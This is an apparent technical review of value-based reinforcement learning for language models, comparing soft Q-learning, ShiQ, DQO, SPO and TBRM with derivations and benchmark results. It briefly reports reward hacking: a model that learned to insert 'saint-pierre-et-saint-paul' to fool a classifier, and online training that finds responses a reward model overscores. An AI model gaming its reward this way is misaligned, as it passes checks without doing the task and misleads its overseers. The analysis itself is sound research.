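DPO doesn't need $V(s_0)$, because the term cancels when two responses share a prompt. A method that learns from single responses does need it, and the methods below differ mainly in where they get it.

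### Soft Q-learning for text in 2021

Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to text in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, three years before *From r to Q*. They wanted to train generators for tasks with few or no good demonstrations. They defined the logits as soft Q-values and trained them on one-step and multi-step versions of the loss, first on existing text and then also on the model's own samples.

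In one task, the model had to write a sentence that follows logically from another. The training data were poor: a classifier put the average probability that an example sentence followed at only 50 per cent. At a given level of diversity, soft Q-learning produced more valid sentences than maximum likelihood combined with policy gradients. Soft Q-learning did worse with the one-step loss alone than with the combined loss. In another task, the model had to fool a classifier into judging that a sentence followed from any premise. It learned to build its sentences around the name "saint-pierre-et-saint-paul", which had this effect on the classifier.

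$V$ came from a target network, a slowly updated copy of the model that is held constant when computing the gradient. This is standard in Q-learning, but it causes trouble when $V$ is the log-sum-exp of the logits. The gradient then reaches the logits only through $\log\pi$, which doesn't change when the same offset is added to all of them. Suppose one token remains to be chosen, token A has reward 2, token B has reward 0, and both logits start at zero. If the logits are separate parameters, every update raises one by as much as it lowers the other, so their average stays at zero, while the correct soft Q-values average 1. With equal numbers of A and B in the data, training converges to a policy that gives A probability 0.74 instead of 0.88. If the samples come from the current model, the error in $V$ averages out and the policy is right. A real network can also change its offsets indirectly,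 through parameters that different states share.

Guo and colleagues also reported that, in preliminary experiments, they had trouble fine-tuning a model already trained by maximum likelihood, a difficulty that matters more today. They suspected a mismatch between the two objectives, since pre-training doesn't treat logits as Q-values.

### Why a naive update fails on a pre-trained model

*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact diagnosis. It starts from a simple one-step loss that keeps the reference model outside the Q-function, then changes it in three ways.

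The first change makes the trained model usable on its own. If the network outputs $Q^{\text{out}}$, sampling requires multiplying by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both models have to run for every token. Adding $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to the reward makes the policy an ordinary softmax over the logits.

The next change concerns initialisation. With a reward of zero everywhere, the reference model is already optimal, and training should leave it alone. But its logits don't satisfy the Bellman equation, because nothing in pre-training set their offsets. Writing $v(s)$ for the log-sum-exp of the logits, the one-step loss for a response with zero reward starts at

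$$\beta^2\sum_t\big(v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_{t+1}) - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t)\big)^2,$$

where the value after the last token is zero. Suppose the reference model for the tree has logits of 10 and 10 at the start and 12 and 12 after A. Its log-sum-exps are 10.693 and 12.693, and at $\beta=1$ the loss for AA is $2^2 + 12.693^2$, or about 165. For comparison, the grader's reward for AA contributes a gap of only 2. Most of the early gradient would go into moving offsets, which doesn't improve the policy and may damage it, because a network can't easily move an offset without changing anything else.

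Clavier and colleagues therefore define the value relative to the reference model, $V(s) = \beta\,[v_\theta(s) - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)]$. This is potential-based shaping with the reference model's log-sum-exp as the potential, so it doesn't change the optimal policy. When the reward is zero, the loss now starts at zero.

The last change deals with rewards that arrive only at the end. In a table of independent logits, a one-step loss moves information back by one token per update, so the first token of a 300-token response learns nothing until the 300th update. The multi-step equation connects every position directly to the final reward. The complete ShiQ loss applies it from each position $t$ to the end:

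$$\sum_t\left(\sum_{k\ge t}\left[r(s_k,a_k) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_k\mid s_k)}\right] - \beta\big[v_\theta(s_t) - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t)\big]\right)^2.$$

This removes the unknown $C(s)$ that made it hard to read values from SFT and DPO models. If the loss reaches zero on every possible response, $\beta(z-z_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $Q^{\text{out}}$ exactly.

### What the ShiQ experiments show

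The clearest evidence for ShiQ's token-level loss comes from a 5-by-5 grid world. When the only reward was 7 at the goal, ShiQ, DPO and CoPG (which compares the rewards of two complete responses) all learned to collect it. When the grid had a reward of 4 partway and 3 at the goal, only ShiQ consistently collected both. Its loss includes where each reward occurred, while DPO and CoPG use one result for the whole path.

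The language-model experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from Cohere and fixed datasets. On helpfulness and harmlessness data, ShiQ reached about the same reward as CoPG without needing pairs of responses, and a higher reward than DPO. On UltraFeedback, DPO reached a reward similar to ShiQ's but moved much further from the reference model.

ShiQ did better than CoPG and a multi-turn version of DPO on BFCL-V3, a benchmark of function calls over several turns. Token-level rewards should help most in this setting, but the test set had only 40 examples, so the sampling error is about 8 percentage points at a success rate near 50 per cent. The paper doesn't compare ShiQ with PPO or GRPO.

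Ablations on the helpfulness and harmlessness data support most of the diagnosis. Without the correction for initial offsets, training started from a higher loss and ended with lower rewards. The one-step version failed to spread the final reward. But a version that applies the equation only once, from the prompt, did as well as the full loss. This version leaves the offsets after the prompt free, so its logits there need not be soft Q-values. Forcing the later logits to be Q-values therefore brought no visible benefit when the reward came only at the end of a single response.

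### Other sources for the value

*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (DQO; Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to predict $V$. *Soft Policy Optimization* (SPO; Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates $V(s_0)$ by sampling before training begins. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (TBRM; Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) computes $V(s_0)$ from the logits that follow the prompt.

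| Method | Source of V | Networks trained | Responses used in experiments | Main comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Q-learning (2021) | Log-sum-exp of a slow copy | 1 | Existing text and own samples | Maximum likelihood, policy gradients |
| DQO | Separate network | 2 | Fixed set from the initial model | DPO, DRO, rejection sampling |
| SPO | Samples from the reference model | 1 | Own samples and stored ones | PPO |
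| ShiQ | Log-sum-exp minus the reference's, at every token | 1 | Fixed datasets | DPO, DRO, CoPG |
| TBRM | Log-sum-exp at the prompt | 1 | Own samples | PPO, GRPO |

All the methods except the 2021 one also keep a fixed reference model in the loss. DRO uses the same squared gap as the others but treats a whole response as one action.

### A second network for V

DQO defines the Q-value as $\beta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+V_\phi(s)$, where $V_\phi$ is the second network. The language model supplies only the advantage, so its logit offsets do not affect the Q-value. *Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang et al.) fits the same sum to value targets with a squared loss and generates new solutions with the latest model each round.

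Ji and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 4,000 long solutions, then sampled 20 responses to each training problem and labelled them right or wrong. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are for responses generated by taking the most probable token at each step.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 14.3 | 76.6 | 58.6 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 82.0 | 68.2 |
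| DRO | 17.0 | 79.9 | 66.9 |
| Rejection sampling | 23.1 | 82.0 | 71.4 |
| DQO | 25.3 | 83.0 | 74.2 |

Rejection sampling, which is SFT on the model's own correct responses, achieved most of DQO's gain without a Q-function. On a second model, Gemma 7B, DQO beat the best alternative by 1.1 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MATH.

The parameter $\lambda$ controls how far the targets rely on $V_\phi$ for later states. At $\lambda=1$, the targets use the rest of the actual response instead. This setting worked best, and reducing $\lambda$ to 0.95 lowered the GSM8K score by 4.3 points. The result fits awkwardly with the idea of a learned Q-function, because Q-learning usually relies on estimates of the next state's value. Like the ablations of ShiQ and the 2021 method, it suggests that carrying rewards back from the end of the response works better than using those estimates.

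The method also weights each response by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, capped at $e$. Removing these weights from the policy's loss lowered GSM8K accuracy on Gemma from 64.5 to between 56.0 and 58.7. If the model satisfied the equation on every response, each error would be zero and the weights would have no effect, so training evidently ended well short of an exact solution. The weights may help because they reduce the influence of responses that have already become unlikely, and pushing those down further causes the squeezing effect in DPO.

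The second network does seem to learn something useful. In one example, a model had to add up three people's baseball cards and wrote that two unequal numbers were equal. The predicted value stayed between 0.60 and 0.80 before the mistake, then fell to 0.10. It later rose to 0.47 when the model identified a contradiction, although the final answer was still wrong. The example comes from the training set, and the values come from a network trained to predict them, so it is not evidence about values in the logits.

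### A value estimated before training

Cohen and colleagues give a reward of 0 to a program that passes all its tests and −1 to one that fails. They define the value of an unfinished response as the prompt's value plus the log-ratios so far:

$$Q_t = \hat V(s_0) + \beta\sum_{k\le t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_k\mid s_k)}.$$

They prove that these values satisfy the Bellman equation at every token but the last, whatever the model's parameters. Most Q-learning methods have to learn this consistency, whereas here training only has to make $Q_T$ equal the final reward. But the proof uses the same fact that made every model optimal for some reward, so consistency between intermediate tokens is not evidence that the model assigns credit well.

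The starting value is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\exp(r/\beta)]$, which is hard to estimate for difficult problems. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and $\beta=0.1$. The true value is −0.69, but 100 samples will contain no success about 90 per cent of the time, and the estimate is then −1. With that estimate, the equation requires correct programs to become $e^{10}$ times as likely as under the reference model. Their total probability would have to be 22, which is impossible, so the loss can't reach zero.

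Cohen and colleagues report that SPO consistently beat PPO on two sets of competitive programming problems, measured by whether at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Varied attempts help on this measure, and the theory predicts that SPO should preserve variety. They also report that SPO used less memory and ran about 85 per cent faster, since it can train on samples from a slightly outdated model and so copies the model between machines less often.

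### A value read from the prompt

TBRM applies the path-consistency loss once per response. It sets the prompt's value to the log-sum-exp of the logits at the first position and does not correct for the reference model's offset. TBRM is therefore nearly the same as the single-equation version of ShiQ without the initialisation fix.

The fix may matter less here because the scaled reward is so large. Yuan and colleagues divide the reward by $\beta=0.002$, so if a correct answer earns 1, the target is 500, and an initial offset of 10 or 20 is small in comparison. But the same scale makes it doubtful that the trained logits are accurate Q-values. For a problem that the reference model solves half the time, the correct log-sum-exp at the prompt is 499.3, far outside the usual range. A model can learn to answer much more accurately long before its logits reach that scale.

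In the experiments, two Qwen2.5-Math models were trained on about 17,000 competition problems. The table gives the average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the separate scores.

| Training | Responses per problem | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9 | 41.9 |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8 | 42.9 |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6 | 44.1 |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3 | 45.4 |

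TBRM led each comparison by 0.8 to 1.3 points on average, but not on every benchmark. For instance, PPO was ahead on AIME 2024 with the larger model, and GRPO was ahead on OlympiadBench with the smaller one. The scores include no measure of variation between training runs, so leads this small are uncertain. The reductions in memory and time are easier to believe because they follow from the design. TBRM has no value network to train, and it used a third less GPU memory than PPO. With one response per problem, it took about a third of GRPO's time per step and came within 1.3 points of its accuracy.

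In these experiments, TBRM's update is on average a policy-gradient update, although Yuan and colleagues present the method as a value-based alternative to policy gradients. Schulman and colleagues had shown that, on samples from the current policy, the gradient of a squared error like TBRM's is a policy gradient plus a term that fits $V$. Each TBRM step meets that condition because it samples responses from the current model and updates on them. The baseline subtracted from the reward is the prompt's log-sum-exp, which requires neither the separate network that PPO uses nor the several responses that GRPO averages. The good results therefore support using this simpler baseline and an update without clipping, and are weaker evidence that treating logits as Q-values helps.

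### Learning from other models' responses

On responses that the current model didn't write, a plain policy gradient is wrong, but the path-consistency loss still has the right minimum. Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM approaches the optimal policy whatever the source of its data, with an error that depends on how much the distribution of the data differs from those of the learned policies.

They stress that their bound compares the two distributions one state at a time. Comparing whole responses can give a penalty that grows exponentially with length, which researchers had suspected was making such methods fail. For text, however, the distinction disappears because each state contains its full history, so the last state and token identify the entire response. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at each step, while the data contain both equally often.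 The term that enters the bound is 1.04 for one token, about 50 for 100 tokens and about $10^{17}$ for 1,000. The theorem is correct, but its guarantee is weak for long responses unless the data come from a model very similar to the policy.

Random transitions cause a different problem for both one-step and whole-trajectory losses, which then need two independent samples of the next state to avoid bias. Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that their loss would be biased in this case. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), which applies TBRM to arithmetic, argues that working with whole trajectories avoids the problem, but a one-step loss for text doesn't have it either, because appending a token has only one possible result.

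In the earlier search-engine example, the reward after a useful page exceeds the sum of $V(s_0)$ and the log-probabilities by 0.717 at the soft-optimal policy, whichever answer the model gives. The loss can shrink that gap by making both answers more likely. If the data contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this pulls the model from 88 per cent right answers towards 50 per cent. The pulls cancel on average when the samples come from the current model, so agents that use tools are less free to learn from old data.

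### Entropy without a reference model

The 2021 method had an entropy bonus and no explicit reference model. Doing the same in RLHF is risky because the vocabulary is so large, although it would be simpler and save memory. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and $\beta=0.1$, choosing one token uniformly at random gives an entropy bonus of 1.18, more than a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.001 doesn't solve the problem for long outputs, because 1,000 random tokens still give a total bonus of 11.8.

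The entropy bonus also does little to keep text fluent. Suppose ten tokens would lead to a reward of 1 and all the others to 0. At $\beta=0.1$, and ignoring later entropy, the best policy picks one of the ten only 63 per cent of the time. With a KL penalty towards a reference model that already picks one of them 99.9 per cent of the time, the figure is practically 100 per cent. This is consistent with Wulfmeier and colleagues' experiments, in which a plain entropy bonus damaged summaries.

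A small enough $\beta$ avoids random text, but then nothing keeps the model near the kind of text that its reward model can score accurately. Online training keeps generating new responses, which gives the model many chances to find ones that the reward model scores too highly. These responses can be odd, as with the classifier that accepted any text containing "saint-pierre-et-saint-paul".

Guo and colleagues were less exposed to this problem than their objective suggests. The objective has no reference model, but their reward in the sentence-writing task included the log-likelihood of the text under GPT-2. Added to an entropy bonus of the same weight, that term is exactly a KL penalty towards GPT-2.

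### Changing the SFT loss instead

Hong, Dragan and Levine's *Q-SFT* (2024) also gets values from a language model without adding a network for them, but stores them in the token probabilities instead of the logits. It trains with a weighted version of the SFT loss. For example, if a token leads to success 30 per cent of the time, cross-entropy with a weight of 0.3 on that token and 0.7 on the alternatives is lowest when the token's probability is 0.3.

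However, probabilities have to sum to 1, so two tokens that both guarantee success can't both have a probability of 1. The probabilities can represent such values only after rescaling. The trained probabilities are also no longer the policy. According to Clavier and colleagues, the method samples tokens in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\exp(p(a\mid s)/\beta)$, where $p$ is the trained probability, so it has to run both the reference model and the trained one. They object that its theory doesn't guarantee the optimal policy even in the ideal case. The advantage is that training stays close to SFT, so the method doesn't have to turn pre-trained logits into Q-values.

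*Supervised Optimism Correction*, which adds its value-raising term to the SFT loss, attributes the mistakes of beam search to overestimated Q-values. The search prefers a poor step because the model scores the steps that follow it too highly. Suppose a good first step has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations, while a bad first step has a probability of 0.1 and a single continuation with a probability of 0.9. Each good response then has a probability of 0.06 and the bad response has a probability of 0.09, so a search for the most probable response returns the bad one.

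The search in this example can fail even if the model overestimates nothing. The good step is six times as likely as the bad one, but the search looks for a single probable response, and the probability of a good response is divided among several. Concentrating probability on demonstrated tokens would help whether or not the model overestimates.

### Use beyond research experiments

In 2025, Cohen and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning for language models relied almost exclusively on methods like PPO, which learn from fresh samples, and Yuan and colleagues described policy-based methods as dominant. The results for ShiQ, DQO and TBRM come from models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and only the TBRM results include comparisons with both PPO and GRPO. These results don't establish how well the three methods work on much larger models or on responses of tens of thousands of tokens.

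Yuan and colleagues place the training method of Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the same family. They describe its loss as the same squared gap, with $V(s_0)$ estimated from the rewards of several responses to each prompt, but question whether that estimate is accurate when the current model is far from the optimal one. Because the method estimates the value from sampled rewards, it can use path consistency without requiring the logits to be Q-values.
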